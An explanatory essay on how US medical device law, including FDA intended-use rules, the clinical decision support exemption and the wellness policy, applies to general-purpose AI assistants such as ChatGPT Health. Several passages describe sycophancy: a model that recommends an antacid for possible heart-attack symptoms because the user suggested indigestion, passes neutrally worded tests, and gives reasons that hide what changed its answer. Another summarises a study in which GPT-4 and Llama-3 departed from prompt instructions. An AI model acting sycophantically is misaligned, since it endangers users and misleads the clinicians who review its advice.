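# How medical device law treats general-purpose AI assistants that give health advice

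## When software counts as a medical device

General-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that companies offer for any task, including answering health questions. A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, preventing or easing disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and examines the maker's evidence for many of them before they can be sold. It does not regulate general-purpose assistants in this way, and neither do regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Australia. Whether they should depends partly on how each legal system defines a device and partly on whether the evidence regulators require would reveal the mistakes these assistants make.

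More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January the company had put the figure at over 230 million. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include both worried questions about a breast lump and requests for a better exercise routine. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in June that 29% of American adults turn to AI chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month, about the same share as turn to social media. Some users want what a lawyer would call a diagnosis. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) describes how Americans told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for purposes that include making their own diagnoses.

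A man of 58 might type: "My chest has felt tight since lunch and my left arm aches. It's probably indigestion. Can I take an antacid and go to bed?" The assistant replies with a few paragraphs about heartburn and heart attacks. The same reply could come from a program that is a medical device or from one that is not. To classify the program, a lawyer needs to know what the company offers it for, how the company built and tuned it, and what the company knows about the people who send messages like this one, rather than whether the advice is right.

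### The definition turns on intended use

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains the American definition of a medical device, which FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* sets out. A device is an instrument, machine or "other similar or related article" that is listed in an official drug compendium, that its maker intends for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, or that its maker intends to affect the structure or function of the body by something other than chemical action or metabolism. For a chatbot, the relevant condition is the one about diagnosis and treatment.

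Under that definition, a product's capability does not affect whether it is a medical device. A thermometer sold for roasting meat is not one, even though it can reveal a fever, while a thermometer sold for detecting fevers is a device even if it works badly. Likewise, an assistant can produce a good list of possible diagnoses and sometimes a terrible one, but neither fact shows whether it is legally a device.

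American law applies the definition of a device to each software function, meaning each distinct thing a program does, so a single app can have both device and non-device functions. Congress has excluded some functions from the definition, including clinic administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and clinical decision support for professionals that meets four conditions described in the next section.

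### How the FDA establishes intent

The FDA does not simply accept a company's account of its own intentions. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the agency's current rule in *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4). The rule defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. In one criminal trial, the judge told the jury to look for "what a reasonable person would conclude" about the seller's purpose, given all the relevant information.

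The clearest evidence of a product's intended use is the claims made for it on labels, in advertisements or by salespeople. Its design also counts. When the FDA issued the current wording of its rule on intended use in the Federal Register (2021), it gave the example of a stent whose size suits a different use from the one on the label. A product's name can count too, and the FDA's example was a device called "CardioCalm". The circumstances of sale can also be evidence. A court once held that a company's gloves were medical devices partly because the only customer, the United States government, bought them solely for medical use.

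Several commenters wanted the FDA to look mainly or only at promotional claims. The agency refused because a seller could then escape regulation by making no claims or by printing a false disclaimer. It pointed to shopkeepers convicted over synthetic marijuana labelled as incense and marked "not for human consumption", and to a man who sold the active ingredients of prescription drugs "for research only". In a 2000 tobacco case, the Supreme Court majority declined to decide whether claims are necessary for regulation, while four dissenting justices took the FDA's side.

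The remaining kind of evidence, a company's knowledge of how people use its product, matters most for general-purpose assistants. Under 801.4, a use may count as intended if the company knows about it, even if the company neither labels nor advertises the product for that use. But the FDA will not regard a firm as intending a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way.

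OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot rely on this limit to argue that knowing about medical use is different from intending it. The limit protects the makers of authorised devices from becoming liable for doctors' off-label use. It covers only devices that the FDA has already approved, cleared, authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only when health care providers use them. The FDA stated in a Federal Register footnote that its position "does not apply to products that are not already legally marketed as medical products". A general-purpose assistant has no such status, and the man with the tight chest is not a health care provider.

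A company's knowledge that people use its assistant for medical purposes does not necessarily make the assistant a device. Under the regulation, intent "may be shown" by known use, so the agency and the courts decide how much weight to give that evidence. The FDA added that a single piece of evidence will sometimes be decisive and that in other cases several must combine. Some restraint in relying on known use seems unavoidable, because search engine companies also know that people type in their symptoms.

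### Applying the test to an assistant

At least for OpenAI, much of the evidence about claims, design and knowledge is public. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the company's dedicated health feature "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. The company uses their reviews to measure and improve how the model handles health questions, and one stated aim is better recognition of when a person needs urgent care. OpenAI also runs automated monitors for factual errors across its health traffic, which amounts to billions of messages a week. The company plainly knows that people like the man of 58 use ChatGPT, and it has tuned the product with them in mind.

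In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile conclude that ChatGPT Health is already a device, whatever its disclaimer says. Much of their argument is that if nothing in the product stops people from seeking a diagnosis, that openness is itself a design feature. This is probably the weaker half of their case, because the FDA's examples of design that indicates a medical purpose all involve something that fits a product to a medical use, such as the size of a stent, rather than the absence of a barrier. The physicians' 700,000 reviews seem much closer to the FDA's examples.

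OpenAI could argue that teaching a model to send a man with chest pain to hospital is a precaution against a use the company foresees and cannot prevent, rather than an offer to diagnose him. This argument has some support in the Federal Register, where the FDA said it would not treat a firm's safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use of a drug as evidence that the firm intends that use. The analogy is limited because the drug in that example was already approved for another use, and because the physicians' work for OpenAI covers far more than warnings.

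The agency also said that claims may matter more when a product has no physiological effect, and gave honey as its example. Text on a screen has no such effect either. But the statute also covers products for diagnosis, which don't have to act on the body, such as software that analyzes scans.

The FDA could make a serious argument, based on the wording of 801.4, that a general-purpose assistant has a medical intended use. It is much harder to predict how a court would respond. The agency relies on precedents about products such as drugs, gloves and sterilisers, often with a seller who was hiding something, as with fake incense. An assistant that also writes cover letters is very different from those products.

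### What device status would require

A device maker's duties depend on the device's risk. All makers are subject to what the FDA calls general controls, under which they register with the agency, list the product, run a quality system and report adverse events. Most devices of moderate or high risk also need premarket review, in which the FDA examines evidence before the device is sold.

| Route | Usual devices | What the maker has to show |
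|---|---|---|
| Exempt from premarket review | Most of Class I (low risk), some of Class II | Compliance with the controls; no submission before sale |
| 510(k) notification | Most of Class II (moderate risk) | "Substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on sale, in intended use, technology and performance |
| De Novo request | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, without an equivalent device to lean on |
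| Premarket approval (PMA) | Most of Class III (high risk) | Safety and effectiveness in the device's own right, with clinical evidence |

The 510(k) route relies on comparison with a device already on the market, which makes it difficult to use for anything new. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counted about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with marketing authorisation. Most had been cleared through 510(k), and most were in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Apparently none used generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. A company seeking review of a general-purpose assistant at that point would have struggled to find an equivalent device, and would probably have needed a De Novo request or a PMA.

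### Enforcement discretion and guidance

The FDA has said it will not enforce its device rules on some products that meet the definition of a device, a policy known as enforcement discretion. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for its outside advisers, restates how this policy applies to software. The agency intends to oversee only those device functions that could put a patient at risk if they failed to work as intended. It has a similar policy for general wellness products, which are low-risk products for healthy living that make no claim to diagnose or treat disease.

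A product that the FDA doesn't regulate may therefore fall outside the statute, in which case only Congress can bring it in. Or it may fall within the statute, but the agency has decided not to act, a decision it can later reverse.

The FDA mostly sets out these choices in guidance documents, which explain how it reads the law and what it plans to enforce. Guidance is not binding, unlike statutes and regulations such as 801.4. An agency can change a regulation only after publishing a proposal and answering comments, which can be slow. The FDA proposed a revision of 801.4 in 2015, issued a version in 2017 that never took effect, and finished in 2021. During that last round, one commenter asked the agency to turn its guidance on what companies may say about their products into binding rules, because guidance does not restrain the Department of Justice. The FDA declined to do so in that rulemaking.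 The agency can change guidance faster, and the Congressional Research Service describes recent updates to the guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support as a somewhat deregulatory shift.

### Why a language model fits the rules badly

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. A model that can serve as the basis for many different products is called a foundation model. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that foundation models are not generally intended for use as devices, and that other companies usually build the applications that might be. ChatGPT is an exception because OpenAI both develops the model and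 sells the assistant to the public. Whether the model is a device therefore doesn't determine whether the assistant is one.

Device review starts from a fixed purpose. If software flags possible strokes on brain scans, a reviewer knows what goes in and what should come out, can compare the output with radiologists' judgement, and can work out how much harm a missed stroke would do. An assistant takes free text. The FDA noted that a user's description may combine facts in a way that never came up during development, and that the same input may yield different outputs on different occasions. The man with the tight chest might next ask about his blood pressure tablets, then ask for help with a letter to his landlord. That conversation is hard to assign to a risk class, and the FDA acknowledged that it may struggle to classify a generative device when "the device's intended use is not well-defined".

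The product also keeps changing. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay much the same. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to file a predetermined change control plan, which spares them a new submission for each modification the plan describes, but this helps only with changes they can describe in advance. OpenAI released one default model for its free users in March 2026 and another in May, and reported in June that the rate of health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. If the monitors are accurate, users benefited, but a reviewer who had tested the March model would have learned little about the one people were using by the summer.

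A reviewer also has to decide what kind of mistake to look for. The FDA's papers discuss hallucination at length, where a model produces false content when answering a prompt. Sometimes a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In an alignment failure, the model has the knowledge to do better but behaves against the user's real interest. The most common example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

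A model could wrongly recommend an antacid in reply to the message about indigestion for either reason. It might lack the information that an aching left arm can accompany a heart attack, or it might have that information but recommend the antacid because the man said he probably had indigestion. The two replies could be identical. To tell the causes apart, a tester would have to repeatedly send the same symptoms without the man's theory, because the answers vary by chance. If the model reliably recommends the emergency department for the neutral version but an antacid when the man's theory is included, it had the information. That model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of neutrally worded cases.

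## The American exemption for clinical decision support, applied to a chatbot

Clinical decision support is software that offers information or recommendations for a decision about a person's care, such as a program that warns a doctor when two prescriptions interact. Congress created an exclusion for it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in what is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company whose assistant suggests diagnoses might hope to use the exclusion, but a software function has to meet all four of the statute's criteria.

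FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January.

### The four criteria

Under Criterion 1, a function loses the exemption if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body. The FDA reads "medical image" broadly enough to include a holiday snapshot that software analyses for a medical purpose. A "pattern" means multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that people with diabetes wear. One of the agency's examples is software that analyses an image of an abnormality and produces a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. The software is a device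 because it analyses an image, even though a prioritised list is otherwise an acceptable output.

Criterion 2 requires the function to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines. Symptoms, age and a single laboratory result all count. The FDA also expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks and peer-reviewed literature, to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Its examples include a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis based on guidelines. The agency would leave that program alone unless it used information that nobody could trace to accepted sources. Agency staff confirmed at a March event for industry, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the program would then fail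 criterion 2. Language models learn from message boards as well as medical textbooks, so a model that looks up current guidelines before answering probably has a better chance of meeting the criterion than one that answers from its training alone.

Under criterion 3, the function must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA counts as a professional anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or similar body to give care, including nurses, pharmacists, dentists and speech-language pathologists. The software may offer options to inform the professional's judgement, but it may not replace or direct it. It fails if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A prioritised list of treatments for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, meets the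 criterion, but a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take before a meal does not, because the patient is not a professional.

Criterion 4 requires the maker to intend that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and the required inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, and have the software flag missing data. The maker may use another approach that also allows independent review.

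The agency's examples set a demanding standard for this criterion. In one, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence, but the program is still a device because the doctor can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

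### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Congress wrote the criteria, and they have not changed since 2016, but the FDA has changed how it applies them. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the FDA's new text with the 2022 version criterion by criterion and find the most substantive changes under criterion 3. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave the user a single answer rather than a list of options. The law firm Covington explains that developers seemed to need a list for every situation, even where good practice left only one choice.

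The FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger, like the FDA staff who presented the guidance in March, say that the software still fails criterion 3 and that the FDA has merely chosen not to regulate it. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate", as Covington points out, so developers have to guess which software the policy covers.

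The FDA has also loosened its treatment of risk scores. Its 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output that failed criterion 3. The FDA has deleted that statement, and its examples of software it does not intend to regulate now include a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would still be a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

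Software for urgent decisions is no easier to exempt than before. The FDA moved its objection to such software from criterion 3 to criterion 4, and the correction of 29 January only deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect, since such software was already a device. Covington concludes that the revision as a whole is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington also notes that the guidance does not address artificial intelligence, despite the publicity around its release, and contains no new policy for consumer health chatbots.

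### The same symptoms from a doctor and a patient

Suppose the man of 58 from the earlier example has a problem that develops more slowly. He has been thirsty and tired for four weeks, he has an itchy rash on both shins, and a laboratory has measured his fasting blood glucose at 140 mg/dL, in the diabetic range. He types this into an assistant and asks what is wrong and what to do. His doctor types the same facts into the version that the company offers to professionals. Both versions run on the same model, and both reply that type 2 diabetes is the most likely explanation, that a repeat test would confirm it, and that there are two other possibilities to consider.

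The doctor's version can qualify for the exemption. Its inputs are typed symptoms and one laboratory result, and its output is a list of options for a professional. Whether it also meets criterion 4 depends on what the company shows the doctor about the basis for the list. The patient's version fails criterion 3 because the patient isn't a health care professional. It also fails criterion 4, because the statute requires that "such health care professional" be able to review the basis.

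The doctor's version qualifies because the company intends it for doctors. If she opened the public version on her phone instead, it would not qualify just because she is a licensed doctor.

Now each of them adds a photo of the rash. The doctor's version fails criterion 1, because the model is analysing an image for a medical purpose, and the FDA's examples treat image analysis as failing criterion 2 too. She could stay within the exemption by typing "red, scaly patches with sharp edges" instead. The reason for the difference is that a trained person has already interpreted the rash when she describes it, whereas the software has to interpret the photo itself.

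A glucose monitor trace has the same effect. The single laboratory value was medical information, but two weeks of sensor readings form a pattern, which fails criteria 1 and 2. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling. Its examples treat software that uses daily blood panels from a hospital patient as exempt if it also meets criterion 4, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a device. It would be unclear from these examples how to classify the software if the man typed in three finger-prick results a day for two weeks.

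The message about a tight chest and aching arm raises a problem under a different criterion. Because the message is plain text, the assistant meets criteria 1 and 2. But the FDA classes software as a device if it uses heart tracing reports and blood enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. An assistant might avoid giving a specific diagnostic output by offering the doctor a list of possible conditions with heart attack at the top. It would still fail criterion 4, because the FDA considers a doctor unlikely to have time to review the basis for the list. Emergency care may well be the only clinically appropriate recommendation, but the new enforcement discretion policy wouldn't help because it applies only to functions that meet the other criteria.

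| What the user enters | Version offered to doctors | Version offered to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Typed symptoms and one laboratory result | Can qualify, if the doctor can review the basis | Fails 3 and 4 (no professional) |
| The same, with a photo of the rash | Fails 1 and 2 (image) | Fails all four |
| The same, with a glucose monitor trace | Fails 1 and 2 (pattern) | Fails all four |
| Typed symptoms of a possible heart attack | Fails 4 (no time for review), and 3 if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive | Fails 3 and 4 |

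### Why the exemption stops at the professional

The right-hand column has no passes because, according to the FDA, software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". None of the four criteria sets a required level of accuracy, so an assistant that diagnosed better than most doctors would fall outside the exemption if its maker offered it to the public. A mediocre assistant for doctors could qualify and be sold without FDA review.

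The FDA's sentence doesn't settle whether a general-purpose assistant is a device. It comes from non-binding guidance, and a product that doesn't qualify for an exemption is a device only if it also meets the basic definition, which depends on intended use. OpenAI could therefore argue that the sentence doesn't apply to ChatGPT because ChatGPT has no function intended to give patients medical recommendations. But if the company accepts that ChatGPT has such a function, it can't claim the exemption for decision support.

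Drafts of the 2022 guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer decision support, according to Covington, but the FDA left that policy out of the final version and did not restore it in 2026.

The U.S. Code also bars the FDA from regulating a product's non-device functions as devices when the product combines them with device functions, although the agency may assess how they affect the device functions. An assistant's help with cover letters would therefore not be regulated as a device function even if its health answers were. When Congress wrote this rule in 2016, it presumably had in mind programs with separable functions. In a chatbot, one model answers everything through one text box, so it is not obvious where the health function begins.

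The statute's criteria for withdrawing the exemption also suggest that Congress saw the professional's review as a safeguard that could stand in for the FDA's. The FDA can withdraw the exemption from a particular function if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. In making the finding, it must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how far the function is meant to support a professional's clinical judgement, whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice, and who will use the software and where.

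The reasoning is plausible for the man with diabetes. His doctor can examine him, look up his other medicines and notice when a recommendation doesn't fit. The man knows his own symptoms better than his doctor does, but he probably can't tell whether a guideline applies to him.

A licence, though, is a crude measure of whether someone can check advice. A speech-language pathologist counts as a professional for a question about insulin, while a mother who has managed her son's diabetes for ten years does not. The FDA partly corrects for this under criterion 4 by assuming, in its examples of exempt software, that the intended professional has enough training to assess the evidence, but it makes no similar allowance for an expert parent.

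### Whether a doctor can review a model's reasons

A language model can readily generate an explanation of its recommendations. If the doctor asks why diabetes is at the top of the list, the output will cite the glucose result, the thirst and the relevant guideline. Asked about language models at the March event, FDA staff said that a function built on one "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but they did not say what would be sufficient.

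Whether an assistant meets this requirement depends largely on what "basis" means. It could mean the facts and guidelines that support a recommendation, which the doctor can check however the model arrived at it. An assistant could well satisfy this reading by linking to the guideline and showing how the patient's details match it. "Basis" could also mean what actually led the software to its answer. The mammogram example supports this second reading, since one of that program's faults was that the doctor could not learn which variables had influenced the recommendation.

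The second reading is much harder for a language model to satisfy. The model generates its reasons by predicting text, as it does everything else, so they can be medically sound without being what produced the answer. Suppose the doctor mentions that she suspects stress. A sycophantic model might move stress to the top of the list and give respectable reasons for it. She could check each reason and find it true without learning that her own remark had changed the order.

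Even good reasons help only if the doctor examines them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. According to the FDA, it can lead a doctor to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. If the model leaves out the steroid tablets that raised the man's glucose, a doctor who would have thought of them unaided may overlook them. The agency holds that the bias increases when action is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats time-critical software as failing criterion 4.

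The guidance offers little evidence for this concern. Cooley objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. The complaint about the citation is fair, but it doesn't show that doctors resist bad advice from a machine, and doctors used to urgent decisions may still lack time to check a program's reasoning during one.

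Some doctors believe they don't rely too heavily on language models. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of general practice trainees in Germany, one trainee described using the models to look for missed diagnoses: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Participants typically worked out their own ideas before consulting the model, which should help because it gives them something to compare the answer with. But doctors who relied too heavily on a model might not notice, and interviews wouldn't reveal it. A better test would give doctors wrong recommendations with convincing reasons and count how many they rejected. Criterion 4 treats explanation as a protection against over-reliance, but that protection may work poorly if a fluent explanation also makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

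### Trying to keep a chatbot within the exemption

A company might try to qualify for the exemption by instructing a model to give doctors only the kind of answer that the criteria allow. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, by Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025), tested whether general models would follow such instructions. Weissman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the work in *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute.

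The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 with prompts in which a clinician enters information about a case, asks for advice, and then asks for more as the patient's condition changes. They gave the models one or several examples of answers that would count as non-device under the FDA's guidance. To allow for chance variation, they ran every combination of inputs five times and recorded the proportion of outputs that met the criteria for a device.

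Despite the examples, both models gave device-like decision support in many clinical settings, especially in time-critical scenarios. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considered reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, both of which are steps for a trained clinician.

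These results show that a few examples in a prompt did not reliably control those two models. It is doubtful that they hold for current assistants, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, and newer models generally follow instructions better. Five runs per combination are also too few to catch uncommon lapses. If a model broke the rules in one answer out of ten, all five runs would still comply about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The cases were simulated, so the study did not measure how clinicians would act on the answers.

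The legal standard has also changed since the researchers did their work. Until the 2026 revision, software that gave a single specific recommendation counted as a device. Some non-urgent answers that give one might now fall under enforcement discretion, but the emergency answers would not. A device-like answer also doesn't establish what the maker intended, and Weissman says only that these tools would likely meet the criteria for regulation if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

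Weissman is also sceptical of the rule that the study applied. He criticises the FDA for assuming that a clinician cannot adequately review advice in an emergency. He also says that the FDA has not clearly defined "time-critical emergency" or what it means to understand the basis for a recommendation. The study used these ideas without testing whether they are right.

Following instructions more closely would not necessarily make the models safer. A model that gave only non-device answers might respond to a cardiac arrest with a balanced list of options, or with nothing, when the person needs chest compressions. Weissman suggests better methods for constraining what a model will answer, and also a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to a particular disease or use. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope. He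 would also consider different rules for clinicians and bystanders, since much of the emergency advice in the study, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what a bystander ought to do. The current exemption does not cover advice to bystanders, because it applies only to software that supports health care professionals.

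## ChatGPT Health and the ways a general assistant stays outside review

A company that offers its assistant to patients cannot use the exemption for clinical decision support. It could still argue that the product has no medical intended use, or that it is healthy-lifestyle software, which Congress has also excluded. If those arguments fail, it could cite the FDA's stated choice not to regulate simple symptom checkers, and the agency's policy of reviewing only the device functions of a mixed product. ChatGPT Health is a good test of these arguments because OpenAI has published so much about what the product does.

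### What OpenAI launched and what it has changed

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. The company promised to use this data to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments, compare insurance options, and plan diet and exercise. One suggested question was "How's my cholesterol trending?" The announcement included the disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment. The fine print, quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions*, is even closer to the statute's wording: the platform is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

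OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health through a waitlist and excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It gave no reason in the announcement. Possible reasons include device law and data protection law.

On 23 July OpenAI opened the feature to adults across the United States as "Health in ChatGPT" and dropped the separate space. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. With permission, ChatGPT can now use connected records in any chat, for instance to suggest a restaurant that suits someone's allergy. The July announcement says that the feature supports medical care and does not replace it, but omits the sentence about diagnosis and treatment. The omission probably means little. Executives repeated the sentence to reporters that week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available,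 moving deeper into consumer health*, and OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* still included it in the autumn.

The help page also describes things ChatGPT does without a question from the user. When a user selects a laboratory result, ChatGPT explains what it means and how it has changed. It may also send "proactive updates" when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data, but since September new connections have started on a setting called "Allow low-risk actions". Parents can switch Health off for linked teen accounts, which suggests that some people under 18 can now use it. The feature is still limited to the United States.

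OpenAI sells separate products for clinicians and hospitals, and it says the consumer version is not intended for clinical use. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that can operate health care software, but only for the institutional product.

Other companies have introduced similar products. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that paying American subscribers could connect their health records to Claude. Amazon has launched an assistant called Health AI. In an essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile class it among the chatbots tied to a regulated payer or provider of care. When a clinic is regulated, its patients have someone accountable to complain to, but that regulation does not amount to FDA review of the clinic's software.

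OpenAI's usage policy fits awkwardly with ChatGPT Health. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reported that the policy of 29 October 2025 barred people from using ChatGPT to get "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Medical advice was one of the policy's two examples. OpenAI told the broadcaster that this was not a new change and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information. Ten weeks later, the company announced ChatGPT Health, whose selling point is that it tailors answers to a person's medical records. The policy and the product are consistent only if explaining a man's blood test in light of his history counts as information rather than advice. The policy also restricts the user, not the software. The man of 58 who asks whether he can take an antacid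 and go to bed is arguably breaking the rules, but ChatGPT would normally answer him.

### Whether a disclaimer can settle intended use

In May 2026, Martin and Peile wrote that it was plausible that OpenAI had worded its marketing to avoid the definition of a device. They argue that the wording can't succeed because the FDA may consider more than promotional material.

The text of 801.4 supports them on that point, and nothing in it gives a company's denial more weight than other evidence of intent. In January OpenAI also wrote that physicians had shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and that it evaluates the underlying model "against clinical standards". The disclaimer is also narrower than the statute, which covers the cure, mitigation and prevention of disease as well as its diagnosis and treatment. The omission is more likely to be loose drafting than a concession,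 but a government lawyer would surely mention it.

The rule in 801.4 describes how to establish intent but does not require the FDA to act, so it does not support the claim in Martin and Peile's essay that the agency "should be obligated" to act against ChatGPT Health. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), a case about the FDA's refusal to act against drugs used for lethal injection, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress also wrote into section 520(o) that its software exclusions do not limit the FDA's enforcement discretion.

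Under the argument that openness to symptom questions is a design feature, training an assistant to handle those questions carefully is, oddly, also evidence of a medical purpose. Only an assistant that refuses to answer them is clearly safe legally. A refusal would keep the man with the tight chest from getting bad advice about antacids, but unless it came with a warning, it would also keep him from hearing that he should call an ambulance.

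The FDA gives disclaimers some weight. One example in *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk products for healthy living, is a wearable sensor that measures electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin. The maker advertises it to elite athletes, labels it for exercise and fitness only, and disclaims any use in diagnosing a condition. The FDA will leave it alone if the maker has validated the values. The disclaimer is believable because the customers, the advertising and the label are all consistent with it.

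By that standard, OpenAI's disclaimer is believable for some features and not for others. It is most convincing for visit preparation. If ChatGPT turns the diabetic man's four weeks of thirst and tiredness into a one-page summary with five questions for his doctor, the doctor still makes the diagnosis. Explaining a laboratory result is harder to classify. A printed report usually marks a glucose of 140 mg/dL as high, and a textbook could tell him what fasting glucose measures, but telling him what the number means together with his thirst and his rash is close to diagnosing him.

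Suggesting causes of a symptom is closer still. OpenAI did not list it among the uses of ChatGPT Health in January, so there is little express claim to point to. Evidence of intent would have to come from what the company knows about its users and how it trained the model.

### Healthy-lifestyle software

Congress excluded software functions intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, as long as they are unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Some of what ChatGPT does with health data clearly fits this exclusion. For example, a screenshot in the July announcement shows it recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner to a user who had missed a workout.

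The FDA's wellness guidance goes further than the statute. The agency issued the current version on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The guidance covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness, and the FDA says it does not intend to examine whether they are devices. A maker may mention a chronic disease if it is well understood that healthy habits help with it. One of the FDA's examples is a product that promotes sleep, a balanced diet and a healthy weight, which "may help living well with type 2 diabetes". The FDA considers whether the maker specifically expresses the link as "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease. A function that suggests evening walks to the man with diabetes on those terms has a good claim to be covered by the policy.

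It would lose that claim once it turned to his blood test. According to the FDA, a product is not a general wellness product if its labels, advertising, user interface or functionality include references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, guidance on treatment, or claims of clinical accuracy. The list follows a passage about products that estimate bodily measurements such as blood pressure, and presumably applies only to those, since a ban on naming any disease would contradict the FDA's own diabetes example. Even so, it shows where the FDA thinks wellness stops, and an assistant can't usefully explain a fasting glucose of 140 without mentioning diabetes or the threshold for it.

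Preparing for a visit about an illness doesn't fit the wellness policy either, but OpenAI has less need of the policy here because it can fairly argue that this was never a device function. Suggesting that chest tightness might be heartburn or a heart attack plainly relates to diagnosis, so neither the exclusion nor the guidance covers it.

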